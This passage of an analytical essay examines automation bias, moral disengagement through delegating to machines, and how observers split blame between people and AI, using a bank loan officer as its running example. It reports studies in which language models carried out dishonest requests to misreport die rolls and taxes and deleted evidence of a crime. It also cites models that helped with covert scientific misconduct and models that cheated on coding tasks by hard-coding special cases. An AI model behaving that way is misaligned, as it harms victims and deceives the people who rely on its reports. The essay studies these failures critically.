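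Workload may matter too. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less and missed more defects. They did not put the effort they saved into the task for which they alone were responsible. This makes it harder to argue that they were allocating attention sensibly, unless they thought rest was the best use of that effort.

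### Professionals checking AI output

Students searching for scratches have little at stake, so professionals might do better. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

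Doctors can miss errors when they review drafts written by AI. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

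Because every physician worked from AI drafts, the simulation cannot show how many mistakes they would have made without help. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that comparison. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time by themselves and 50% of the time with the AI's advice. The advice lowered their accuracy on those cases, but they would have got many of them wrong without it.

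The size and frequency of errors also matter. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors planted by the researchers, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. Human review can do much better. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers have good reason to keep looking when errors are that common, but they get less practice at finding them when the system is better.

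Social loafing cannot explain why some professionals follow bad advice even after doing the work themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first without AI and then with it. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make the wrong switches more frequent, although the mental-shortcut account would predict that it did. It did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

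A grading experiment isolated the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers in Greece student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that either a colleague or an AI system had assigned it. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part, and the suggested mark was always five, which was too harsh for work that deserved an eight and too lenient for work that deserved a two. Teachers corrected the lenient mark about equally often whatever its source. They were less likely to correct the harsh mark if they thought it came from AI, which widened the gap between their final marks and the fair ones by 22%, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

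If the teachers had thought AI was more accurate than their colleagues, they would probably have corrected both kinds of error less often. Megalokonomou attributes the difference to people assuming that a strict machine is competent. A refusal is also a strict judgement, so a loan officer might question the model less when it refuses applicants than when it approves them. She might also fail to notice unfairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025) found that banking and recruitment professionals followed a discriminatory AI system as often as a fair one.

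Asking professionals whether they check may not help. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed the American public in May 2025 (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026), and about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. They may well have been telling the truth. The students who said they had worked hard on the circuit boards were also telling the truth, as far as anyone could measure, but they still missed a third of the robot's errors.

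### Blame for predictable inattention

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how the operator treats evidence against the machine. In the weak form, she never consults it, though she easily could. They consider this negligent when the stakes are high, because her role requires her to look. In the strong form, she considers the evidence but follows the machine anyway. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows that the model's data include too few people with such incomes, but he accepts its high-risk label because it has usually been right. They object that he has substituted his general trust in the system for the reasons about this applicant, which he was there to weigh.

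They think deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task whose results people cannot check, or could check only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. They also hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, so an officer who made mistakes because they had only one minute per file would not be showing it.

The students who followed the robot fit neither form. They looked for evidence that it was wrong, so they were not negligent in the weak sense, and they did not knowingly disregard what they saw. Looking without noticing may be the most common kind of failure in a job that consists of checking a good machine. For example, an officer might open every file and look at every page without noticing the salary that should have made her stop.

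Predictability alone does not excuse a failure. Traffic engineers can predict that a wide, straight road will tempt many drivers to speed, but those drivers are still at fault because each of them could have slowed down. Likewise, a bank officer who misses one of the model's errors is not excused just because the bank could forecast that its officers would miss half of them, though it can seem harsh to treat each miss as a personal failing.

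Inattention differs from speeding because an officer cannot decide to notice something the way a driver can decide to slow down. She can only do things that make noticing more likely, such as opening the file, taking a break, or forming her own view before she looks at the model's score. If she skipped these steps when she had the time and knew they mattered, she had the control that blame requires. If she took them and her attention failed anyway, it is hard to say what she should have done differently.

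Zimmerman, who ties blame for ignorance to a knowing fault, would excuse her. His critics could reply that many people would blame someone who forgets a child in a hot car, although he never decided to forget. On this view, the officer is to blame if a reasonably careful person in her position would have noticed the salary. Experiments can help apply that standard. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. If even very experienced readers are wrong more than half the time under these conditions, a single wrong rating is weak evidence of carelessness. It would be stronger evidence if nearly all of the reader's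 colleagues had got the same case right.

The law may treat such lapses differently from morality. *The possibility of AI-induced medical manslaughter* (2023) argues that calling an AI system's decisions "advisory" is a legal fiction that can leave health workers unjustly exposed when the system fails. It prefers a test of subjective recklessness to one of gross negligence. Under the recklessness test, a court considers whether the defendant knew of the risk and unreasonably took it. A doctor who sincerely believed she was checking carefully would probably not be convicted under that test, though a patient's family could still think she should have done better.

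The case against the bank is easier to make, because its managers can plant known errors among the files and count how many the officer catches, while she has no way to notice the ones she misses. If they find that she misses half and change nothing, they have accepted that rate of wrongful refusals on the applicants' behalf. This does not automatically clear the officer. If she saw these results, she would lose the excuse of not knowing, as she would after the software's warning about her speed, provided that she had time to assess each file before looking at the model's score.

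## How delegating to a machine can loosen moral restraint

Unlike a loan officer who misses the model's errors, some people gain when a machine acts badly on their behalf. Suppose a manager at the bank wants fewer borrowers from a poor district, but the law forbids refusing people because of where they live. He could order the loan officers to refuse them, but he would have to say what he wanted, and the officers might object. Or he could tell the data team to make the model maximise profit, and not ask how. If the model then gives applicants from that district lower scores, he gets fewer borrowers from there without having asked for it.

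### The moral cost of a dishonest gain

People often pass up a dishonest gain even when nobody would catch them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the discomfort people feel at seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. Delegation can reduce this discomfort because someone or something else carries out the act. A vague instruction can reduce it further because the person never has to spell out the dishonest part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat* gives the example of telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it, instead of telling them which lie to put on the form.

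The psychologist Albert Bandura called this and similar manoeuvres moral disengagement. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* defines it as a set of mental mechanisms by which people temporarily detach their moral standards from their actions, so that they feel less responsible and can still think well of themselves. The manager can keep believing that discrimination is wrong and still feel less responsible for it by telling himself that the model set the scores.

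Delegating to another person can also loosen moral restraint. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people could have a delegate divide money between them and a stranger. They tended to pick the delegates who gave the stranger the least, and some who would have been generous themselves used the delegate to avoid responsibility for giving less.

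### Cheating through a machine

Köbis and colleagues tested the idea with a die-roll task. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so that a reported six paid six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The experimenters varied how participants instructed the machine:

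| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants (about) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each face of the die | 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | 50% |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Sets a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

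The percentages were about the same in the first study, where 597 people had no choice about delegating, and in the second, where 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a participant choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. Five other settings were compromises between accuracy and profit, which may feel innocent simply because they are moderate. The pattern held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. But the experiment does not separate the effect of a vague instruction from the effect of an easy way to cheat a little.

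Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Vague instructions can't explain the drop, because a participant who tells the machine to report every roll of one as a six has spelled out the lie. People may find it easier to cheat when the machine does the reporting. They may also find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to tell ten separate lies.

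The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could stay vague, but about half delegated whichever kind of machine they were offered. People did not seem to seek an excuse for wrongdoing, but many used one once they had it.

The cover does little to reduce their actual responsibility. A participant who turns the dial to "maximize profit" controls the setting, and he can easily see that the machine can beat an honest total only by misreporting. If he avoids thinking about it, he resembles the man who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread. The bank manager has a better excuse because a model can also raise profits honestly, so he may truly not know what it is doing. But he is still to blame for his ignorance if he avoided finding out because he suspected the answer.

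### Whether the delegate refuses

People can now instruct a machine in ordinary language, as they would a person, so Köbis and colleagues could compare the two kinds of instruction directly. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for machines and those for humans. In a similar experiment on tax, 695 people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

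Human and machine delegates differed far more in their compliance than in the instructions they received. The human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. The machine delegates, four large language models, carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

Machines' greater obedience matters even if people never ask them for more cheating than they ask of humans. In the die-roll experiment, 55 of the 390 writers, or 14%, asked the machine for full cheating. At the machines' rate of obedience, about 13 of every 100 delegated tasks would end in full cheating, compared with about four to six at the human rate. A manager who gives a discriminatory order to an obedient model instead of to loan officers removes the chance that someone will refuse.

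Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited the model from misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's message. General reminders about fairness worked on GPT-4, but the other three models still mostly complied with requests to cheat.

These models are now old, since Köbis and colleagues ran them in January 2025 and the newest dated from December 2024. Results from later tests are more mixed. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and was lying injured in the basement. The chief executive then wrote that he had dealt with the employee permanently, and asked the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day. The models suppressed evidence in 105 of 160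 runs, but four of the 16 models never did.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four, had carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. A model that misreports die rolls for a few cents may still refuse to cover up a violent crime, so the die-roll results are a poor guide to how models handle serious wrongdoing.

The wording of a request also affects whether a machine refuses it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models on *SciIntBench* (2026), a set of requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data, each written in more open and more covert versions. The models refused 85% of the most open requests but only 33% of the most covert. When Meguimtsop and Acuna separately asked whether the most covert requests involved misconduct, the models identified misconduct in 91%, yet they had complied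 with about two-thirds of those. Across all the wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of the requests it recognised as misconduct and GPT-4o with 72.5%. Indirect wording can therefore make wrongdoing easier both by sparing the person from stating it and by making the machine less likely to refuse.

Someone who only sets a goal may get cheating without asking for it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave coding tasks to 44 versions of AI models, which cheated in 64.4% of 2,640 attempts, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. The rate ranged from 100% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to zero for three Claude models released that September and October.

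Machines sometimes behave better than people. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), investors who wanted to hear that a fraudulent scheme was sound pressured human and AI advisers. Between 16% and 26% of the humans reported suppressing their warnings, depending on how obvious the fraud was, while the AI advisers suppressed theirs in at most 8% of responses. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models almost always refused to help users evade legitimate rules.

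A current model would therefore often refuse a manager who openly asked it to discriminate. He might get further by disguising the request, setting only a profit target, or choosing a model less likely to refuse. The last option is tempting. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose delegates based on how those delegates had reported past die rolls, people preferred dishonest ones, and they chose completely dishonest machines more often than completely dishonest humans.

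### Handing over a moral choice

Delegation might also loosen restraint when nobody has to lie. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code. This made the experiment much longer, but about 35% chose it, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

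Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who already meant to keep more money may have been more inclined to use it. The people most likely to involve the AI, however, had generous dispositions and would normally have given more, which counts against this explanation. Tontrup and Sprigman think such people had the most to gain from involving it, because acting selfishly makes them feel guiltier. But a generous person can still intend to be selfish on a particular occasion, so an experiment that randomly assigned people to the AI would provide stronger evidence.

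In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) removed the selfish motive. Participants earned nothing from their choice between two real donations, one that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would give vitamin A to seven children. They could hand the choice to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. Among 4,843 Germans and Americans, 27.8% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 18.3% of those who could delegate to a person. Those who delegated felt less responsible, and the drop was larger with an AI.

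People may have delegated to the AI because they thought it would choose better. In an earlier round with 800 participants, mostly students, 44% of those who delegated to the AI gave this as their reason, while 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief is partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, 2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale. Participants who could delegate to a person rated AI the same in both cases. This is consistent with people talking themselves into trusting a machine when they want to avoid a choice, but the effect is small.

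Choosing between two good charities is also closer to the hospital's choice of who gets the ventilator than to cheating. Danaher thinks delegating the hospital's choice can be a reasonable way to spare people anguish, but delegation could give the same relief to someone who is doing wrong. Some people may also hope that others will punish them less for what a delegate does, although Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that people delegated to machines no more than to humans when punishment was possible.

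### Ordering a person or a robot to give a shock

If delegating to a machine were enough to loosen moral restraint, people should order more harm from a machine than from a person. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) tested this with real, mildly painful electric shocks. A participant pressed a button to order "shock" or "no shock", and either a person or a simple mechanical device carried out the order. She earned five euro cents for each shock and watched the victim's hand twitch on live video. In another condition, she was only an intermediary who passed the experimenter's orders on to a person, and the experimenter ordered a shock on half of the trials.

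| | Commanding a person | Commanding a robot | Passing on orders to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks in 60 trials, study 1 (38 people) | 24.3 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Shocks in 60 trials, study 2 (48 people) | 22.5 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Felt responsibility, study 1 | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Felt responsibility, study 2 | 76% | 86% | 56% |

Commanders ordered about the same number of shocks whether a robot or a person delivered them. In the second study, they felt significantly more responsible when commanding the robot, perhaps because there was no other human to share the responsibility with.

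These results fit the idea that vagueness matters more than the machine. Caspar and colleagues' participants had no room to be vague, because they gave an explicit order every time, the robot always obeyed, and they saw the result at once. The study is less informative about delegation in general, because every participant gave orders to someone or something. The only available comparison was with people in an earlier study who had delivered the shocks themselves, and the number of shocks did not differ significantly.

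The larger difference was between deciding and passing on a decision. Intermediaries felt much less responsible than commanders. But Caspar and colleagues also measured temporal binding in the second study, and it was about the same in all three conditions. An officer who confirms the model's refusals because her managers expect it may feel much as the intermediaries did. The intermediaries could still refuse, though, and ten people in each study did so on some trials to spare the victim.

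### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegation can also improve behaviour. In their experiment, six players each started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot held at least 120 units at the end, half of the group's money, they all kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. Each player was better off if the others paid, but the group would probably lose everything if too many held back.

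Some groups played for themselves. In others, each player chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, or set the rules of a program, and then could only watch. Mixed groups had three people and three programs.

| | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People playing for themselves | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Players chose a ready-made program | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Players set a program's rules | 7 of 8 (88%) |
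| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The improvement is uncertain because there were so few groups. In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated reached the target, but a gap at least this large between them and the 12 human groups would arise by chance about one time in five. Earnings also varied more between players when they delegated, so some programs contributed less while others covered the shortfall.

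Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as commitment devices. A person playing round by round may start generously and then hold back, out of temptation or because she fears that others will exploit her, whereas a program carries out the original plan. They cite related work by de Melo and colleagues, in which people acted more fairly when they used programs, but also when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. If the programs did work as commitment devices, the benefit comes from planning ahead, and a binding written promise might work as well as a machine.

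Planning ahead does not have the same benefit in the die-roll task. Players have no one else to fear and risk nothing by cheating, so the plan the machine carries out may be to lie. In the collective game, players could lose everything by being selfish. Those who set a program's rules in that game also had to specify what it would pay, so they could not ask for a high profit and leave the method to the machine.

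Even if delegation increases cooperation, the increase might not last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with one another on their behalf. Moral agents increase cooperation at first, but over time they make cooperative preferences rarer among people, so fewer people want such agents. Nobody has observed this in practice, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about how preferences spread.

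The bank could also use its loan model as a commitment device. In a calm month, its managers could decide that an applicant's district must not affect the score and have the engineers build that rule into the model. The rule would then hold in a bad month, when the managers might be tempted to drop it, but only if they could not quietly have it changed.

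## How observers divide blame between person and machine

People who let a machine do their cheating may hope that others will blame the machine. Psychologists mostly study observers' reactions through vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented case and rate the parties in it. The results seem to conflict, since people blamed the human more in some experiments and the machine more in others.

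### What goes into a judgment of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blaming as a series of questions that an observer answers, often without noticing:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
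4. If so, did the agent have reasons that justify it?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

Observers would judge the bank's manager and its loan officer along different paths. If the manager set a profit target in order to shed borrowers from a poor district, he acted intentionally, and observers would ask about his reasons. The officer did not intend the wrongful refusals, but her job was to catch them, so observers would ask whether she could have done so with one minute per file.

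These questions overlap with the control and knowledge conditions. Malle and colleagues think people ask them because blaming someone in public can do damage, so others expect the blamer to give reasons. A person can call an act wrong without explaining why, but it is not acceptable to say someone deserves blame without giving a reason.

Observers may not consider these questions in that order. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that blame, causal judgments and thoughts about what might have happened can all influence one another. An observer who is already angry with the loan officer may find it easy to imagine her opening the file, and may then see her as more of a cause. In three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, people rated an actor who knew something relevant to the outcome as more of a cause than an ignorant actor who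 did the same thing. They could also think of more ways the knowledgeable actor might have changed the result.

When observers judge a machine, they also consider how much mind it seems to have, such as the ability to plan or feel, and its perceived autonomy, or how free it seems to choose its own goals and means. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one, and gave a robot that behaved autonomously more of the blame or credit even when its autonomy had not contributed to the task. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), people who saw more mind in an AI system held it more responsible and blamed the company less. But the AI's average share was only about 8 points out of 100, compared with 40 for the programmer, 35 for the company and 17 for the government.

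### When nobody knows who erred

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, used cases much like the loan officer's. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loan applications. The first member was human, and the second was either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found the team at fault, but participants never learned which member had gone wrong. They divided the responsibility with a slider that ran from 0, if the first member had none of it, to 100, if the first member had all of it. Some participants imagined being the first member.

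| Failure | Whom participants judged | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial details (study 2) | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that borrowers could not repay (study 3) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |
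| Discrimination (study 4) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People gave the human a share of responsibility 7 to 13 points larger when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. (Nyilasy and colleagues' overview puts the largest difference at 14, but their detailed results imply 13.) They did so even when they were the human in question, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame elsewhere. In the first study, participants with an AI partner kept slightly less than half of the responsibility, so they still shifted some blame, but less than they would have shifted to a human colleague.

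Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. Participants in the second study thought the human had much more freedom than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise in the human's share. Participants in the fourth study also attributed less mind to an AI partner than to a human one, but this difference did not account for the shift.

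The test was not quite fair to the second explanation. Participants rated autonomy straight after responsibility and on the same kind of slider, so someone who had moved the first slider towards the human might have moved the second the same way out of habit or to be consistent. They rated mind on a separate seven-point scale, and only for the partner. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their predictions in advance. But the basic result appeared in all four studies, so it is much better supported than the explanation for it.

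### When the AI chooses the means

In the first study in Carro and Lagnado's (2026) *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read that a man called Henry Brown had asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decided on its own to do this by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause and better able to foresee the harm.

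In a second study, some participants read that Brown had explicitly told the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts. The blame ratings reversed, with 87 for Brown and 47 for the AI. Others read that Brown had told the AI he wanted funds for a political campaign but had not asked it for anything, and that the AI had come up with both the goal and the hacking. The AI had much more autonomy in this version than in the one where Brown asked for money, yet people blamed it no more (73 against 74). They seem to have cared much more about who chose the harmful means than about who chose the goal. Brown also received 49 for doing little more than talking about his plans, which suggests that some people use the middle of a scale when they are unsure.

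Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Combining the two studies gives the blame that people assigned to a human and to an AI for the same part:

| Part in the hacking | Blame when a human played it | Blame when an AI played it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
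| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

The human received more blame in every row. So in the original story, people blamed the AI more than Brown because of what the AI did, and they would have blamed a human hacker even more. The two columns come from separately recruited groups, and those who read the swapped stories were about seven years older on average, but that alone is unlikely to have produced gaps of 20 to 40 points.

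To explain this, Carro and Lagnado use Mark Alicke's culpable control model, in which observers consider whether someone acted freely, physically caused the harm, and wanted or foresaw it. An AI that hacks as instructed seems to have had little choice, but a human could have refused, so observers infer that he wanted the money too. That inference has some basis, since the human delegates in Köbis and colleagues' experiments refused most requests for full cheating, while the machines carried out most of them.

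Another study added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company released the AI to beat its competitors, despite knowing from tests that it could attack banks. Brown then asked the AI to do the hacking. Participants blamed him more than the developer, though they thought the developer was better placed to foresee the harm. In the other version, the company had skipped the tests and Brown had asked only for money. Participants rated the developer and the AI as causes of the harm to about the same degree.

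Adding the developer hardly changed people's ratings of the AI, but it lowered their ratings of Brown, especially when he had asked only for money. That is odd, because this version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised, which gave people a new reason to blame him. Participants rated each party separately and could have given everyone 100, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming Brown any less.

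Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, was an even smaller change to the story but had a similar effect. In the version where Brown had asked only for money, blame for him fell from 50 to 28, even though the story added no new people and his actions were the same.

### Cars and their drivers

Awad and Levine (2020) studied cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a person or a machine. The car kills a pedestrian in both of the study's scenarios. In one scenario, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver errs. In the other, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to intervene, so both err.

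The averages for the first experiment, which had 786 participants, appear in an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. They combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility, from 0 to 100:

| Who erred | Primary driver | Secondary driver |
|---|---|---|
| Only the secondary driver | Human: 19 | Machine: 84 |
| Only the secondary driver | Machine: 16 | Human: 87 |
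| Both | Human: 78 | Machine: 53 |
| Both | Machine: 57 | Human: 73 |
| Both | Human: 74 | Human: 74 |
| Both | Machine: 68 | Machine: 69 |

When only one of the two drivers sharing a car erred, people blamed that driver about as much whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both erred, people blamed the machine less than the person, and less than they blamed a machine that shared the car with another machine.

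This finding appeared in all five of Awad and Levine's studies, but its size varied widely. The human received about 17 points more than the machine in the first two studies. In the fourth, which presented the story as a newspaper article, the gap was 11. The fifth repeated that design with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans and found a gap of less than 3. That gap was still statistically significant, and 33 of 40 demographic groups showed a gap in the same direction. But most Americans probably favour machines much less than the early studies suggest.

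Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, removed the second driver and got the opposite result. Each participant read several stories, either about human drivers or about automated cars that made the same mistakes. Participants blamed the cars more, although they thought the cars were more likely to make mistakes. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to a higher standard, but had no data to test this. This difference does not always appear. In the 2018 version of the shared-driving paper, a lone machine and a lone human that failed to swerve both scored about 76.

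Blame can also depend on what the agent decides. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment on a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

### Devices that only give warnings

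*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) studied an AI assistant that only gave the driver information, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, they held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and held the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they held the assistant 137 points more responsible if it had been active, so they gave it far more credit than blame.

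Participants nevertheless described the assistant as a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story without calling the device AI, and the device's rating no longer rose when it was active. The driver's rating still fell by about 17 points, though the main analysis found no reliable effect. The AI label therefore clearly affected how people judged the device, but it is less certain that it helped the driver.

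It is surprising that a warning reduces the driver's blame, because a driver with an active assistant knows more than one without, and people usually see a knowledgeable actor as more of a cause. Perhaps observers thought more about the assistant having monitored the road than about what the driver now knew.

### Why the findings disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado's first study compares a human and an AI that did different things, while their role swap compares a human and an AI that did the same thing. Franklin and colleagues also compare a human and an AI that did the same thing, but with nobody to share the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a human's share of the blame in two kinds of team. People can therefore blame Brown's AI more than Brown and less than a human hacker without contradiction. *Blaming the Machine,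 Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, also notes that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison.

Longin and colleagues found that observers held a driver less responsible when the driver had AI help than when the assistant was inactive. Nyilasy and colleagues found that observers held an employee more responsible when the employee had an AI partner than when the partner was human. These results are compatible because the studies compared AI with different alternatives. Together they suggest that observers treat an AI as something between an instrument and a colleague, which takes some responsibility off the person but less than a colleague would.

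Nyilasy and colleagues' slider also makes their result ambiguous. Participants could not move it towards the human without moving it away from the AI, so they may have blamed the human more or merely blamed the AI less. The car experiment used separate scales, and its results suggest the second reading. A human primary driver scored 78 with a machine partner and 74 with a human one, but the secondary driver's score fell from 74 to 53 when a machine took that place. If these averages are converted into shares, the human's share rises from 50% to 59%, which is within the range Nyilasy and colleagues found. Nearly all of the rise comes from the machine's lower score. If the loan studies work in the same way, the human's share of blame rises mainly because people blame an AI partner less than a human one.

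Differences in comparison and scale don't fully explain why observers in the loan studies put about 65% of the responsibility on the human, while those who read that Brown had asked only for money blamed the AI far more than him. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had taken the initiative and that Brown had not asked for a crime. Participants in the loan studies were told only that the team was at fault, so they had to guess which member had room to choose, and they apparently guessed the human. Perceived autonomy could therefore explain both results, if people assume that the human had the discretion until they are told that the AI chose the harmful means.

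The car studies partly support this. Whether a driver was human or machine affected blame when both drivers had erred, but not when one obvious mistake caused the death. People may therefore rely on their general ideas about humans and machines when the facts do not show who was at fault. The role swap does not fit this explanation, because people blamed the human more even though the facts were plain. One possible reason is that the hacking was intentional and the crash was a mistake. On Malle and colleagues' account, observers ask about reasons when an act is intentional, and about duty and ability when it is a mistake. "I was told to" is a better reason for a machine than for a person who could have refused, whereas the car stories gave a human and a machine in the same seat the same duty.

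Nyilasy and colleagues also think that calling the human and the AI a team leads people to consider roles and constraints instead of simply blaming the AI. They did not test this, since every story described a team. A researcher could test it by giving everyone the same loan failure and describing the model as a teammate to half of them and as software to the other half. Longin and colleagues found that a label can matter, but they removed the label "AI" rather than "team".

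Public opinion of the loan officer would therefore depend heavily on which details a journalist reported. If the journalist wrote only that an AI-assisted team had refused qualified applicants, readers would probably put most of the blame on her. They would be more likely to blame the model if they learned that it had started marking down short credit histories by itself. If the journalist also described the engineers who had skipped a test, Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that blame would fall more for her than for the model.

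### The limits of invented cases

Everyone in these experiments knew that nobody had died or lost money. Awad and Levine accept that this may affect the answers, but point out that the large differences researchers have found between imagined and real cases mostly concern what people would do themselves, not how they judge others. That defence works for the car studies but is less help to Nyilasy and colleagues, because half of their results concern people judging themselves. Accepting 56% of the responsibility for an imaginary loan failure has no consequences, and an employee whose job was at risk might accept less.

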